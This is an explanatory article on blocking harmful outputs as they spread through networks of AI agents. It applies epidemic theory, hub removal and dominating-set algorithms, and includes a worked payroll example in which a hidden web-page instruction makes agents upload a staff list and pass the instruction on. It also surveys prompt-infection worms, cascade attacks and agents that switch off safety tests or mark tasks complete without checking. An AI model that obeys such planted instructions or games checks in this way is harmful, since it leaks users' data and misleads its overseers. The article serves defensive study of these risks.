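# Blocking the spread of harmful outputs through networks of AI agents

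## Agent networks, relayed outputs and what it means to block a node

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model works through a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. The model reads the task, chooses an action such as running a search or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), written by engineers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The longer definition in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also says that an agent keeps information from one step to the next and can communicate with other agents.

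Developers put agents into groups to divide up work that is too large for one agent. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent splits a question among subagents, which search in parallel and report back. On the company's internal test, this system beat a single agent by 90.2%. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental option in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, that lets agents message each other directly and draw tasks from a shared list. The connections that make such groups useful also carry mistakes and attacks from one agent to the next. One response is to intervene at only a few well-chosen points in the group. How well this can work depends on what spreads, how it spreads, and how the intervention affects the group's normal work.

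### How one agent's output becomes another's input

Agents pass material to each other by several routes. An agent may send a message, hand over a task with written instructions, leave a file where others will read it, or write to a memory that another agent, or its own next session, will load. The result of a tool call, such as a web page or a database record, may also contain text that another agent put there. A relayed output is any text, file or action plan that one agent produces and another receives by any of these routes and may pass on.

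Indirect routes between agents are easy to overlook. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats coordination through a shared environment as a form of interaction, alongside explicit messages, and some designs favour it. Anthropic's engineers recommend that subagents save certain results to an outside store and send the lead agent only a reference, because content degrades when agents repeatedly summarise it. The full text then reaches its readers without passing through the lead agent, which helps accuracy but means that a check at the lead agent cannot cover everything.

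An agent network is a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node is an agent or a shared store, and each edge has a direction that shows whose output reaches whom. A node's degree is the number of its connections. The glossary in *The structure and function of complex networks* defines a node's in-degree as the number of incoming edges and its out-degree as the number of outgoing edges. A hub is a node with far more connections than most others.

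Agent networks have the same parts as networks of people, but they may become rather different. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect them to be larger, because anyone can copy software quickly and cheaply. They also expect faster interactions, because agents transmit information and act at machine speed, and denser connections, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner. These forecasts are based on the nature of software, not on measurements. If they hold, each change will make blocking harder. A fixed number of blocked nodes will cover a smaller share of a larger network, faster interactions will leave less time to react, and denser connections will offer more ways around any blocked node.

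### A coordinator, four workers and a notes file

Suppose a firm uses five agents to compare payroll providers. A coordinator assigns each of four workers a provider to investigate, receives their findings and writes the final report. The workers do not message one another, but they all read and write a shared notes file, which the coordinator also reads before writing the report. If the file counts as a node, the network has six nodes and 17 directed edges. Each worker has an in-degree of two and an out-degree of two. The coordinator has an in-degree of five and an out-degree of four, and the notes file has the reverse. The coordinator and the file are therefore the hubs of this small network, although the file is not an agent.

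Worker 2 now opens a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction for agents working on this comparison to upload the staff list to a certain address for verification, and to tell their colleagues to do the same. When worker 2's model reads the instruction, that is exposure, and it has done no harm yet. Then worker 2 uploads the list. This is adoption, which means acting on the harmful output or taking it as one's own. Next, worker 2 copies the instruction into the notes file and into its findings for the coordinator, which is onward relay. Worker 2 is the seed, the agent from which the harmful output starts to spread.

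The other agents show that these stages don't always occur together. Worker 3 reads the notes, treats the requirement as irrelevant to its task and carries on. Worker 4 reads the same line and uploads the list, but writes nothing about it, so no other agent is affected through worker 4. The coordinator uploads nothing, but it includes the requirement in its summary of worker 2's findings and then in a follow-up task for worker 1, which had not opened the notes. Worker 1 complies because the coordinator issues all its instructions. The cascade, meaning the set of agents affected directly or through others after a seed, now includes workers 4 and 1.

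Experimenters have to decide which of these events to count. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six coding agents that shared files and could send each other direct messages. They gave one agent a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) that contained an ideology and a drive to spread it. At the end, a language model graded every agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and they counted an agent as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning that it clearly advocated the ideology. This strict test of adoption rightly excludes agents that merely received messages. However, it is better suited to beliefs than to actions, because it would count worker 4, which acted but recorded nothing, as uninfected.

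Epidemic models usually combine the whole sequence into one number, the transmission probability, which is the chance that an affected agent causes a given neighbour to adopt the output and become able to pass it on. If a worker opens the notes nine times in ten, adopts the instruction in a third of those cases, and can always pass it on afterwards, the transmission probability along that route is 0.3. An operator can lower it at any stage by keeping the text from arriving, making adoption less likely, or stopping the relay.

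### What spreads, and how many sources it takes

Much of the attention has gone to injected instructions like the one on the web page. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Lee and Tiwari on "prompt infection", in which each compromised agent automatically forwards the malicious text to others. A cascade can also start without an attacker. *PropGuard* (2026), a system for tracing harm through groups of agents, assigns each harmful step to one of four origins: a message, a tool, a memory, or the agent itself. A coordinator is also a seed if it decides on its own to switch off a program's safety tests to save time and sends that plan to its workers.

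False claims also spread between agents. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) calls it a "cascade attack" when one or more hostile agents plant an opinion and ordinary message passing carries it to the group's final answer. Accidental distortion can have a similar effect. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each round whether the model could still answer factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Finally, agents may pick up a shared convention, such as marking tasks complete before anyone has checked them. A convention is hard to block because no single message need contain it, and each instance may look harmless.

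Sociologists distinguish simple contagion, in which one affected neighbour can be enough for adoption, from complex contagion, in which a node adopts only after several neighbours have. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2017) illustrates the difference with HIV. A single infected contact can transmit the virus, whereas the habits that prevent infection tend to spread only where people see several others practising them. Contagions tend to be complex when adoption is costly, difficult or unfamiliar. A fax machine, for example, is worth little to its buyer until several correspondents own one.

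The same text may spread among agents as a simple or a complex contagion, depending on the agent that reads it. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told a language model how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and measured the probability that the model would accept it too. For agents with an ordinary disposition, the probability rose along an S-shaped curve, as complex contagion predicts. A plausible forecast had a 50% chance of being accepted with three endorsements from experts, but needed 9.4 from unreliable peers to reach the same level. Agents instructed to be credulous accepted after one endorsement, and agents instructed to be sceptical never accepted. The study used two small models that gave one-word verdicts about weather and commuting times,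 so the curve for an instruction to upload a staff list could look quite different. Agents may also be easier to influence than people. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, repeated two choice experiments from human research with five language models and found that the models had lower adoption thresholds than the human subjects.

### Four ways to block a node

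A blocking node is a node that an operator removes, silences, filters or hardens so that it does not pass on the harmful output. The four measures stop different things and damage the payroll comparison in very different ways.

Removing a node is the bluntest option. If worker 3 is removed, one provider goes unexamined unless another worker takes it on. Without the notes file, the workers can't see what the others have found. Without the coordinator, nobody assigns tasks or writes the report. Even weak coordination wastes work: when Anthropic's lead agent gave its subagents a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. More work is lost if the operator also suspends every agent that depends on the removed one. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a system of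 17 agents in which a single failure blocks six others and leaves ten running. The same rule would halt the entire payroll team, because each node in it lies downstream of every other.

An operator can instead silence a node by cutting its outgoing edges while the agent keeps running. This stops the agent's outputs from spreading but doesn't stop its other actions, so a silenced worker 2 can still upload the staff list. The operator can still inspect the running agent. The rest of the team loses its findings and may also lose time. In Anthropic's research system, as the company described it in 2025, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish, so one slow subagent could delay the whole system. A coordinator that waits in this way needs to be told that worker 2 will not answer.

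Filtering keeps the agent and most of its traffic in the network. In one operating mode of Claude Code, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) reviews every message between agents before delivery and stops those it blocks from reaching the recipient. This adds computation and delay to all messages, and the filter wrongly withholds some harmless ones. Filtering may still be the better choice. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) compares a message filter with methods that monitor agents or alter the graph, and finds that those methods stop part of the spread but often reduce the chance of a usable final product. The same experiments suggest that detection achieves little unless the system then isolates or undoes what it detects. It is also difficult to filter every route. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tests checks at every boundary in a chain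 of four agents, which has few boundaries. The payroll team has 17 edges, and a filter on the coordinator's messages alone would catch the instruction on its way to worker 1 but miss it when worker 4 read it in the notes.

Hardening changes how an agent responds and leaves its connections alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the system prompt made agents almost immune to them. Claude Code labels messages from teammates as coming from another agent, not the user, and teammates cannot grant permissions on the user's behalf. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports an experiment by Peigné and colleagues in a simulated chemical laboratory with seven agents. They gave each agent a false memory of refusing a malicious request. The rate at which the laboratory avoided an explosion rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, and to 90.0%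 when the agents also remembered warning their peers. In this setting, the protection barely affected the agents' willingness to accept unusual but harmless requests, which stayed near 87% throughout.

Hardening an agent can also make it reject useful information. The sceptical agents of Banerjee and Moghaddas rejected plausible claims as firmly as implausible ones, however many peers endorsed them, and a worker like that would also ignore a colleague's correct warning about the web page. An agent hardened against adopting a harmful output may still relay it, as the coordinator did in its faithful summary. The main attraction of hardening is that it scales. Hammond and colleagues think a small number of similar models will probably power many agents. If so, one change to a model could harden thousands of nodes, though a single flaw could also expose them all.

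### Choosing nodes under a budget

Every measure has a downside, so an operator of a large network will want to apply it in few places. The blocking budget is the number of nodes that the operator may block. Hammond and colleagues suggest concentrating monitoring on the most critical nodes and connections, but there is more than one way to decide which are critical. High-degree removal blocks the nodes with the most connections first. Another approach is to find a dominating set, a group of nodes chosen so that every other node is directly connected to at least one of them. A fair comparison is to run the same outbreak with and without the blocks, over many possible seeds, and weigh the reduction in average cascade size against the work that the network no longer does.

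Even in the payroll team, removing a node with a high degree may not contain an outbreak. In the worst case, every agent adopts and relays an instruction on sight. If worker 2 is the seed, removing the coordinator protects none of the other workers, because they read the instruction in the notes. Removing the notes file protects none of them either, because the coordinator passes the instruction on. Removing both hubs confines the instruction to worker 2 but leaves four workers with no means of working together. Filters at the same two nodes would also confine it, with far less disruption, if they caught the text. Removing worker 2 alone would be enough too, but only if the operator knew where the outbreak had begun and acted before the first relay.

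Now suppose the contagion is complex, so that a worker adopts the instruction only after receiving it from two different nodes. Each worker has only two incoming edges, one from the coordinator and one from the notes file. Blocking either hub leaves each worker with one source, so a budget of one protects all three workers.

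## What epidemic theory predicts about blocking a few nodes

The payroll team is small enough that an operator can trace every route through it by hand. For a network of thousands of agents, the operator can instead use epidemic theory, which predicts from a few averages whether an outbreak will grow or die out, and how many nodes the operator must block to stop the growth. The models below assume that the contagion is simple and that each affected agent has a separate chance of affecting each of its neighbours.

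### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

Lowell Reed and Wade Hampton Frost formulated the standard epidemic model in unpublished work in the 1920s. It divides a population into susceptible individuals, who can catch the disease, infected ones, who can pass it on, and recovered ones, who are immune. Many writers call the third group "removed" because it also includes individuals who die. By analogy, a susceptible AI agent has not adopted the harmful output, an infected agent has adopted it and can relay it, and a recovered agent can no longer adopt or relay it, perhaps because an operator has shut it down.

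In the simplest version, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let s, i and r be the fractions of the population in the three states. If infected individuals make contact with others at a rate β and stop being infectious at a rate γ, then

ds/dt = −βsi,  di/dt = βsi − γi,  dr/dt = γi.

Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the infected fraction grows only if β is larger than γ. An infected individual stays infectious for 1/γ on average, and so at this stage infects an average of about β/γ others. This ratio is the reproduction number, R. Each generation of infections is larger than the last if R is above 1, and the outbreak dies out if R is below 1.

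Immunising a random fraction f of the population multiplies R by 1 − f, because a fraction f of contacts can no longer be infected. The outbreak therefore shrinks once f exceeds 1 − 1/R. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) cites a 95% immunisation requirement for measles, which corresponds to an R of 20.

### Why hubs dominate the reproduction number

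Each agent reads from and writes to particular other agents, so a model that assumes random mixing doesn't fit. Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, replaced random mixing with a network in which infection travels only along edges. The transmission probability T is the chance that an infected agent infects a given neighbour at some point while it is infectious. If each exchange has a chance r of passing the infection on and there are τ exchanges, T = 1 − (1 − r)^τ. An instruction with a 2% chance of taking hold at each exchange has a T of about 0.2 after 11 exchanges, so an agent that keeps a harmful text in its memory and repeatedly passes it on is much more likely to infect a neighbour than one that sends it once.

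To find R on such a network, suppose the harmful output has just travelled along an edge to a new agent. A node with 100 connections sits at the end of 100 edges and a node with four connections at the end of only four, so an edge leads to a node of degree k with a probability proportional to k. If p_k is the share of nodes with degree k and angle brackets denote an average over all nodes, this probability is kp_k/⟨k⟩. The new agent can pass the output along its k − 1 other edges, and each of them transmits with probability T. Averaging over the possible degrees gives

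R = T × Σ (k − 1)kp_k/⟨k⟩ = T(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩.

Degree enters the formula for R twice, because well-connected agents are more likely to receive the output and can pass it to more neighbours. Hubs therefore contribute roughly in proportion to the square of their degree. Newman derived the same threshold another way. If each edge is marked with probability T, the outbreak affects the agents that a seed can reach along marked edges, and a very large outbreak becomes possible when T exceeds ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩). *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* later showed that this equivalence between outbreaks and marked edges fails when some individuals remain infectious for longer than others. The formula for R still holds, because R is an average and depends on the transmission probability only through its mean.

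Agent networks are directed, so the same reasoning weights each node by its in-degree multiplied by its out-degree. A shared file that everyone reads and writes scores highly on both. An agent that sends reports to hundreds of others and reads nothing they write can start an outbreak but cannot relay one that began among them.

### A network of 1,000 agents

One example is a random network, undirected for simplicity, in which 990 agents have degree 4 and 10 hubs have degree 100. The average degree is 4.96 and the average squared degree is 115.84, so R is T × (115.84 − 4.96)/4.96, or about 22.4T. At T = 0.2, R is about 4.5. If every agent instead had the average degree, R would be about 0.8, and outbreaks would die out without any blocking.

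Random blocking must cover about 78% of the agents to bring R below 1. Blocking only the 10 hubs, 1% of the agents, lowers R to about 0.48. The hubs hold 1,000 of the network's 4,960 edge ends, so about a fifth of an ordinary agent's connections lead to a hub. With the hubs blocked, an ordinary agent that receives the output can pass it on through an average of 2.4 of its three other edges, which gives an R of 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48. By Newman's formula for the average outbreak, a randomly placed seed would then affect about 2.2 agents, counting itself.

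Blocking an agent removes its term, k(k − 1), from the sum in the formula for R. The term is 9,900 for a hub and 12 for an ordinary agent, so blocking one hub lowers R as much as blocking 825 ordinary agents. Blocking nine hubs would leave R at about 0.88, but blocking only eight would leave it at about 1.3, and the outbreak could still grow through the two remaining hubs.

Blocking a few nodes is not enough to stop a more infectious output. At T = 0.6, R starts at about 13.4 and is still about 1.4 after the hubs are blocked, because the ordinary agents can now sustain the outbreak among themselves. The operator must also block about 30% of the remaining agents, roughly 300 of them. Random blocking alone would require far more, 93% of the network.

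The switch comes at a T of about 0.42, where 2.4T reaches 1. Small changes in the agents' behaviour can move a network across that threshold. The payroll team's notes file had a transmission probability of 0.3. If its readers adopted the instruction half the time instead of a third of the time, the probability would be 0.45, and blocking every hub would no longer be enough. Hardening all the agents slightly may therefore make it sufficient to block only a few.

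These figures are approximate. The formula ignores short loops, which is reasonable in a very large network but rough here, because ten hubs with 100 connections each share many neighbours. It also assumes that a blocked node spreads nothing, whereas a hub whose filter missed some copies could still spread those.

### Removing the most connected nodes

Early evidence on removing high-degree nodes came from physicists studying how networks fail. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared random graphs, where most nodes have a similar degree, with scale-free networks, where the share of nodes with degree k falls as a power of k. Most nodes in a scale-free network have few connections, and a small number have very many. They deleted nodes from simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and measured the average shortest path between the remaining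 nodes. In the scale-free network, deleting a random 5% of nodes did not change the average path length, while deleting the 5% with the most connections doubled it.

Deleting still more hubs broke the networks into fragments. The scale-free model broke up after losing the best-connected 18% of its nodes, compared with 28% for the random graph. Real networks broke up sooner, with a 6,209-node map of the internet doing so at about 3% and a 325,729-page sample of the web at 6.7%.

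Albert and colleagues saw this as a weakness that an attacker could exploit. An operator facing an outbreak can also use it for containment, because an output that every agent adopts and relays (T = 1) can reach every agent in the seed's fragment but none outside it. Agents in different fragments can no longer exchange legitimate work either, so the same figures measure both the benefit and the damage of removing hubs.

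*Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) models infections in which a cured node can be infected again, as an agent might be if it reloaded a contaminated notes file after an operator had cleaned its memory. The infection persists when the spreading rate, the ratio of the infection rate to the cure rate, exceeds ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩. In scale-free networks with an exponent between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, so the threshold shrinks towards zero and even a weak infection can persist. Random immunisation then has to cover almost every node to stop it.

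In the same paper's simulations, the benefit of targeting well-connected nodes depended on the network. On a network where nodes had similar numbers of connections, random immunisation ended the infection once it covered about 38.5% of nodes, and choosing the best-connected nodes did no better. On a scale-free network with the same spreading rate, random immunisation failed unless it covered the whole network, while targeting the hubs worked at about 16%. The paper's approximate formula gives about 7% for this setting, so it is more reliable for the trend than for the number of nodes to immunise. The simulations also included an internet map with 6,313 nodes. Immunising a random quarter of them cut the level of infection by less than half, whereas targeting eliminated the infection at very low coverage.

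Later work qualified the claim that infections always spread on scale-free networks. *The structure and function of complex networks* lists several conditions under which a threshold can reappear, including high transitivity, where a node's neighbours tend to be neighbours of each other. Agents that work in teams could well form such networks. A real network also has a finite number of nodes, so its threshold is low but not zero.

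Targeting well-connected agents has no advantage over random blocking when all agents have similar numbers of connections, as some models of attacks on agents assume. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that copy themselves between agents, applies measured success rates to a modelled network in which every agent has five active peers. Multiplying five by the success rate gives a reproduction number of 2.00 for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, and 4.20 for the highly compliant Minimax-M2.5. These values count infections over a single cycle of interaction. If agents instead stay infected until they are cleaned, with a 5% chance of cleaning in each cycle, the reproduction number rises to between 21 and 32. For Minimax-M2.5, stopping the spread by random blocking would mean blocking 76% of the network on the one-cycle value and 97% on the longer one. Because the modelled network has no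 hubs by construction, it cannot show whether an operator could do better by choosing nodes carefully. Cleaning agents more often would help whether or not a network has hubs.

### Finding hubs without a map

High-degree removal requires the operator to know which nodes are hubs. This may be easy within one company's system and nearly impossible across an open network of agents with many owners. Dezső and Barabási (2002), in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, asked how accurately the hubs must be identified. They assumed that an infected node of degree k is cured at a rate proportional to k^α, where α measures the bias towards hubs. At α = 0 the cures are random and the epidemic threshold is zero. Any positive α restores a threshold, and larger values raise it. In their simulations, policies more biased towards hubs also used fewer cures, because they left fewer infected nodes to treat.

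A policy can thus miss some hubs and still help, but a positive threshold does not guarantee control. The threshold must also exceed the actual spreading rate, and a weak bias toward hubs may not raise it enough. A value of α that looks small can still favor hubs heavily. At α = 1, a node with 100 connections receives cures 25 times as often as a node with four.

Cohen and colleagues proposed acquaintance immunisation, a way to find hubs without measuring degree. The method is to pick a random node and immunise one of its neighbours, also chosen at random. This works because following an edge leads to well-connected nodes more often than picking nodes at random does, which is also why hubs matter so much in the formula for R. On scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, random immunisation had to cover essentially every node, while acquaintance immunisation needed to cover about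 25%.

In the network of 1,000 agents at T = 0.2, about 8.5% of agents must be blocked, by the equations of Cohen and colleagues. The operator would ask about 100 random agents to name one neighbour each, and would block the roughly 85 different agents named, including eight or nine of the ten hubs. That is far fewer than the 776 agents that random blocking requires, though most of those blocked would be ordinary agents that happened to be named.

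A stricter version immunises only nodes that at least two others have named, which spares most ordinary agents. By a rough calculation, it would take about 175 queries but only about 18 blocks in this network. The extra queries look worthwhile, because asking for a name is much less disruptive than blocking an agent that has work to do. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) presents another method that uses only local information. On three real social networks and a scale-free model, it was practically as efficient as targeting the hubs directly.

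An operator could adapt the idea to agents by choosing an agent at random and picking one of the sources in its message log. This would tend to find sources with many readers (a high out-degree). The method may also be harder to game than asking agents how many connections they have, since Cohen and colleagues expected less manipulation when people report their contacts than when they estimate their own importance. A compromised agent could still name innocent neighbours to get them blocked, which is a reason to use logs that the agent cannot edit.

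Hubs may not need to be blocked completely. In *Exact solutions of epidemic models on networks*, Newman (2002) calculated the effect of making very high degrees rare, with a cutoff at around 100, in a scale-free network with an exponent of 3. The change affects only 1.3% of the population, but it raises the critical transmission probability from zero to 0.52. For agents, this suggests limiting how many others any one agent can reach directly. The limit would have to cover shared files as well as messages, since a single file could otherwise restore all the removed connections.

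### An epidemic model of agent sessions

The models above describe an outbreak after it has begun and give every agent the same transmission probability. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, Tencent Zhuque Lab, September 2026) relaxes both restrictions. It adapts epidemic theory to unsafe strategies that arise in one agent and spread to others.

The unit in their model is an agent in a particular session, because the strategy lives in the session's context and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Two sessions of the same model can therefore be in different states at the same time. There are four of these:

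- Susceptible: the session has a clean context.
- Exposed: it has received a piece of unsafe work but has not yet produced or carried out a harmful continuation.
- Infected: it can act on the unsafe strategy and export it to others.
- Recovered: it has returned to safe behaviour, or someone outside has contained it.

Recovery gives no lasting immunity, because a reset session can become susceptible again. A session can also go straight from susceptible to infected if it invents an unsafe strategy by itself. The model counts quarantined sessions as recovered too, so a high recovery rate would not show that agents had corrected themselves.

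Spontaneous infections make it possible to calculate how often outbreaks start. If a clean session turns unsafe with probability p_ℓ at decision ℓ, the chance of at least one seed in M independent decisions is

P(seed) = 1 − ∏ (1 − p_ℓ),

where the product runs over all M decisions. Suppose the probability is one in 100,000 each time. A thousand agents that make 100 decisions each then have a 63% chance of producing at least one seed. Real failures may not be independent, since agents often share prompts and model versions. The same average failure rate could then produce long quiet periods followed by several seeds at once, which would be harder to contain with a fixed blocking budget.

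What happens after a seed depends on who exports to whom. Wu and colleagues divide sessions into types, such as different families of models, and collect the possibilities in a table called the next-generation matrix, K. Each entry is the average number of type-b sessions that one infected type-a session will infect:

K_ba = (λ_ab/γ_a) × q_ab.

Here λ_ab is the rate at which an infected type-a session hands off its state to type-b sessions, γ_a is the rate at which it recovers or is contained, and q_ab is the average probability that a recipient adopts the unsafe strategy once exposed. If all sessions are alike, the reproduction number is the expected number of handoffs during an infection multiplied by the probability of adoption.

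R₀ is the reproduction number in a population where everyone is still susceptible. With several types, it equals the spectral radius of K, which is the largest absolute value among K's eigenvalues. *Why the Spectral Radius?* (Brouwer, 2022) explains the reason geometrically. Multiplying the numbers of infected sessions of each type by K gives the numbers in the next generation, and after many multiplications the spectral radius determines whether they grow or shrink. The formula for hubs is the special case where the types are agents of different degrees in a random network. The spectral radius of K is then T(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩.

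The matrix also gives the expected size of a cascade. If the vector v lists the number of seeds of each type, the first generation of new infections is Kv, the second is K²v, and so on. When R₀ is below 1, the sum v + Kv + K²v + … converges to (I − K)⁻¹v, where I is the identity matrix. The expected total is the sum of this vector's entries, 1ᵀ(I − K)⁻¹v, where 1 is a vector of ones.

Suppose a network has two types of agent, coordinators and workers. An infected coordinator infects three workers on average and no other coordinators, while an infected worker infects 0.2 coordinators and 0.1 other workers. R₀ is about 0.83, so outbreaks die out even though each infected coordinator infects three workers. The expected cascade is 13 sessions if it starts with a coordinator and four if it starts with a worker. If the operator hardens coordinators against what workers send them, so that an infected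 worker infects only 0.1 coordinators, R₀ drops to 0.6 and the expected cascades shrink to 6.5 and about 1.8 sessions. If an infected worker instead infects 0.3 coordinators, R₀ reaches 1 and the formula for cascade size no longer gives a finite answer. The best route to block here is from workers to coordinators, although most infections happen in the other direction.

In the model, training agents to invent fewer unsafe strategies makes seeds rarer but doesn't change R₀. Silencing a session lowers its export rate, hardening recipients lowers adoption, and quick quarantine shortens the infection. These three measures all reduce R₀, and an operator can apply each to selected types of session.

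None of this gives a blocking budget for a real system yet, because Wu and colleagues did not measure the export rates, the recovery rates, K or R₀. They say this would require experiments on groups of agents with full records of who read what. They also did not measure the natural rate of seeds. Their only evidence on it is how often agents caused harm on 20 ordinary tasks, and even a run with no harmful outcomes would be compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, tests whether agents carry out a harmful action after inheriting unsafe work, which is partial evidence about adoption. It did not test whether those agents would pass the strategy on, which a cascade requires.

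*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that move between agents' memories, estimates reproduction numbers in simulated populations of language-model agents. It also fits a dispersion parameter, which measures how unevenly the spreading is distributed among infected agents, and finds that a few agents caused most of the infections. In one run with the model Kimi-K2.6, 20 of the 23 infected agents traced back to a single seed. This unevenness suggests that blocking a few nodes could help, but it does not by itself show that the main spreaders are hubs or that an operator could identify them beforehand. The median delay between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was 10 time steps for every model, mainly because of how often the schedule gave agents a turn. The scheduler therefore largely determined how long an operator had to react in that setting.

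## Simulations on recorded human networks: dominating sets against high-degree removal

Epidemic theory works from averages such as the mean degree, but networks with the same averages can have different structures. Each hub may serve a separate group, or all the hubs may serve the same group, in which case blocking one achieves little until the others are blocked too. Researchers can test a choice of nodes to block more directly by removing them from a recorded network, such as a log of who emailed whom at a company, and simulating outbreaks among the remaining nodes.

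Most of the simulations below use a threshold model. Each node has a threshold θ, becomes active once at least θ of its neighbours are active, and then stays active. A threshold of 1 gives a simple contagion, in which every contact transmits, and a threshold of 2 or more gives a complex contagion.

### Distance and coverage

In *Using Dominating Sets to Block Contagions in Social Networks*, Bao, Hancock and colleagues (2022) say they were the first to choose blocking nodes from dominating sets. They generalise the idea with two numbers. The domination distance k is the maximum number of steps at which a member of the set covers a node. The coverage requirement h is the minimum number of members that must cover each node, and a member counts towards its own coverage. The ordinary dominating set has k = 1 and h = 1. Raising k usually makes the smallest possible set smaller, and raising h usually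 makes it larger.

*Blocking Social Contagions via Dominating Sets Using a Modified Integer Linear Program* (Bao, Kuhlman and Ravi) illustrates this on a network of nine nodes, v1 to v9. An ordinary dominating set needs two nodes, such as v2 and v7. With k = 2, any one of v4, v5 and v6 is enough, because each is within two steps of every other node. With k = 1 and h = 2, the smallest set has five nodes.

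Suppose the threshold is 2 and the outbreak starts at v6 and v8. Without blocking, it activates all nine nodes. If the operator blocks v4, the contagion first activates v5, which neighbours both seeds, and then v2 and v3. It stops there because v1, v7 and v9 each have at most one active neighbour and cannot get a second while v4 is blocked. The outbreak reaches five of the nine nodes, or 56%, counting the seeds.

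The choice of v4 was arbitrary, since v5 also dominates the network. The paper's list of dominating sets implies that v5 is the only common neighbour of the two seeds, so blocking v5 would have confined the outbreak to the seeds. A dominating set is chosen without regard to where an outbreak starts, so two equally valid sets can perform very differently against the same outbreak.

### The greedy algorithm

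In their 2022 study, Bao and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best-looking choice at each step and never revises it:

1. For every node, list all nodes within distance k, including the node itself.
2. Give every node a counter that starts at zero and records how many chosen nodes cover it.
3. Score each unchosen node by the number of nodes on its list whose counters are still below h.
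4. Choose the node with the highest score, breaking ties arbitrarily, and add one to each counter that contributed to the score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every counter has reached h or no nodes are left to choose.

An operator with a blocking budget of b blocks the first b nodes chosen. The ranking is the same for every budget, threshold and set of seeds, so the operator needs to compute it only once.

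The coverage requirement, h, controls how much overlap between blocking nodes the algorithm allows. Suppose that 50 agents all read and write two shared files, A and B, while another five agents share a file C. With k = 1 and h = 1, the algorithm might choose A first, which covers 51 nodes. File B then scores only 1, because the 50 agents are already covered, while C scores 6. If the algorithm can choose only two nodes, it therefore chooses A and C, and the 50 agents keep exchanging everything through B. With h = 2, the agents still count after the first choice, so the algorithm chooses B next and cuts them off from each other.

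If h is large enough, the algorithm becomes high-degree removal. With k = 1, a node's list contains itself and its neighbours, so its score starts at its degree plus one. Scores fall only when counters reach h, and a node's counter can never exceed its degree plus one, because only the node and its neighbours can cover it. If h is larger than the highest degree plus one, scores never change, and the algorithm chooses nodes from highest degree to lowest. Even with a smaller h, the first h choices match high-degree removal apart from ties, because no counter can reach h in fewer than h steps.

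High-degree removal can waste blocks too, because it ranks nodes by their original degrees, including links to nodes that the operator has already blocked. For example, a network might have a core of 30 hubs that are connected mainly to each other. Once most of them are blocked, the rest have few live links, but high-degree removal still ranks them ahead of hubs elsewhere. With a moderate h, the greedy algorithm stops counting core members once h of their neighbours are blocked, and it then picks nodes elsewhere.

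### The exact version

A greedy algorithm does not always find the smallest dominating set. Bao, Kuhlman and Ravi therefore compute one exactly. They first add a link between every pair of nodes within distance k, so that covering at distance k becomes covering by a direct neighbour. Each node i then gets a variable x_i, which is 1 if the node joins the set and 0 if it does not, and a commercial solver minimises

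Σ x_i subject to x_i + Σ x_j ≥ h for every node i,

where the second sum runs over the neighbours of i. This is an integer linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints whose variables must be whole numbers.

A node with fewer than h − 1 neighbours cannot satisfy the constraint, even if all of them join the set. The program therefore runs only on the (h − 1)-core, which is what remains of the network after repeatedly deleting nodes with fewer than h − 1 neighbours. This can discard most of the network. In the simulations, however, sets blocked contagions better when they were drawn from a core with only 20% to 30% of the nodes, because the nodes left in the core have high degrees and connect to other well-connected nodes.

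The solver returns an unordered dominating set, so the final step ranks its members by their degree in the original network and blocks the top b. In effect, the exact method is high-degree removal restricted to a dominating set. The exact method and ordinary high-degree removal choose sets with a Jaccard index (the number of shared nodes divided by the number in either set) of 0.4 to 0.6, so sets of equal size share 57% to 75% of their nodes.

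### Domination does not guarantee containment

In a fully connected network, any single node is a dominating set. Removing it leaves the other nodes fully connected, so a simple contagion can still reach all of them from one seed, and a complex contagion with threshold θ can do so from any θ seeds.

The payroll team has the same weakness. The coordinator and the notes file each form a dominating set on their own, but removing either one protected nobody from a simple contagion.

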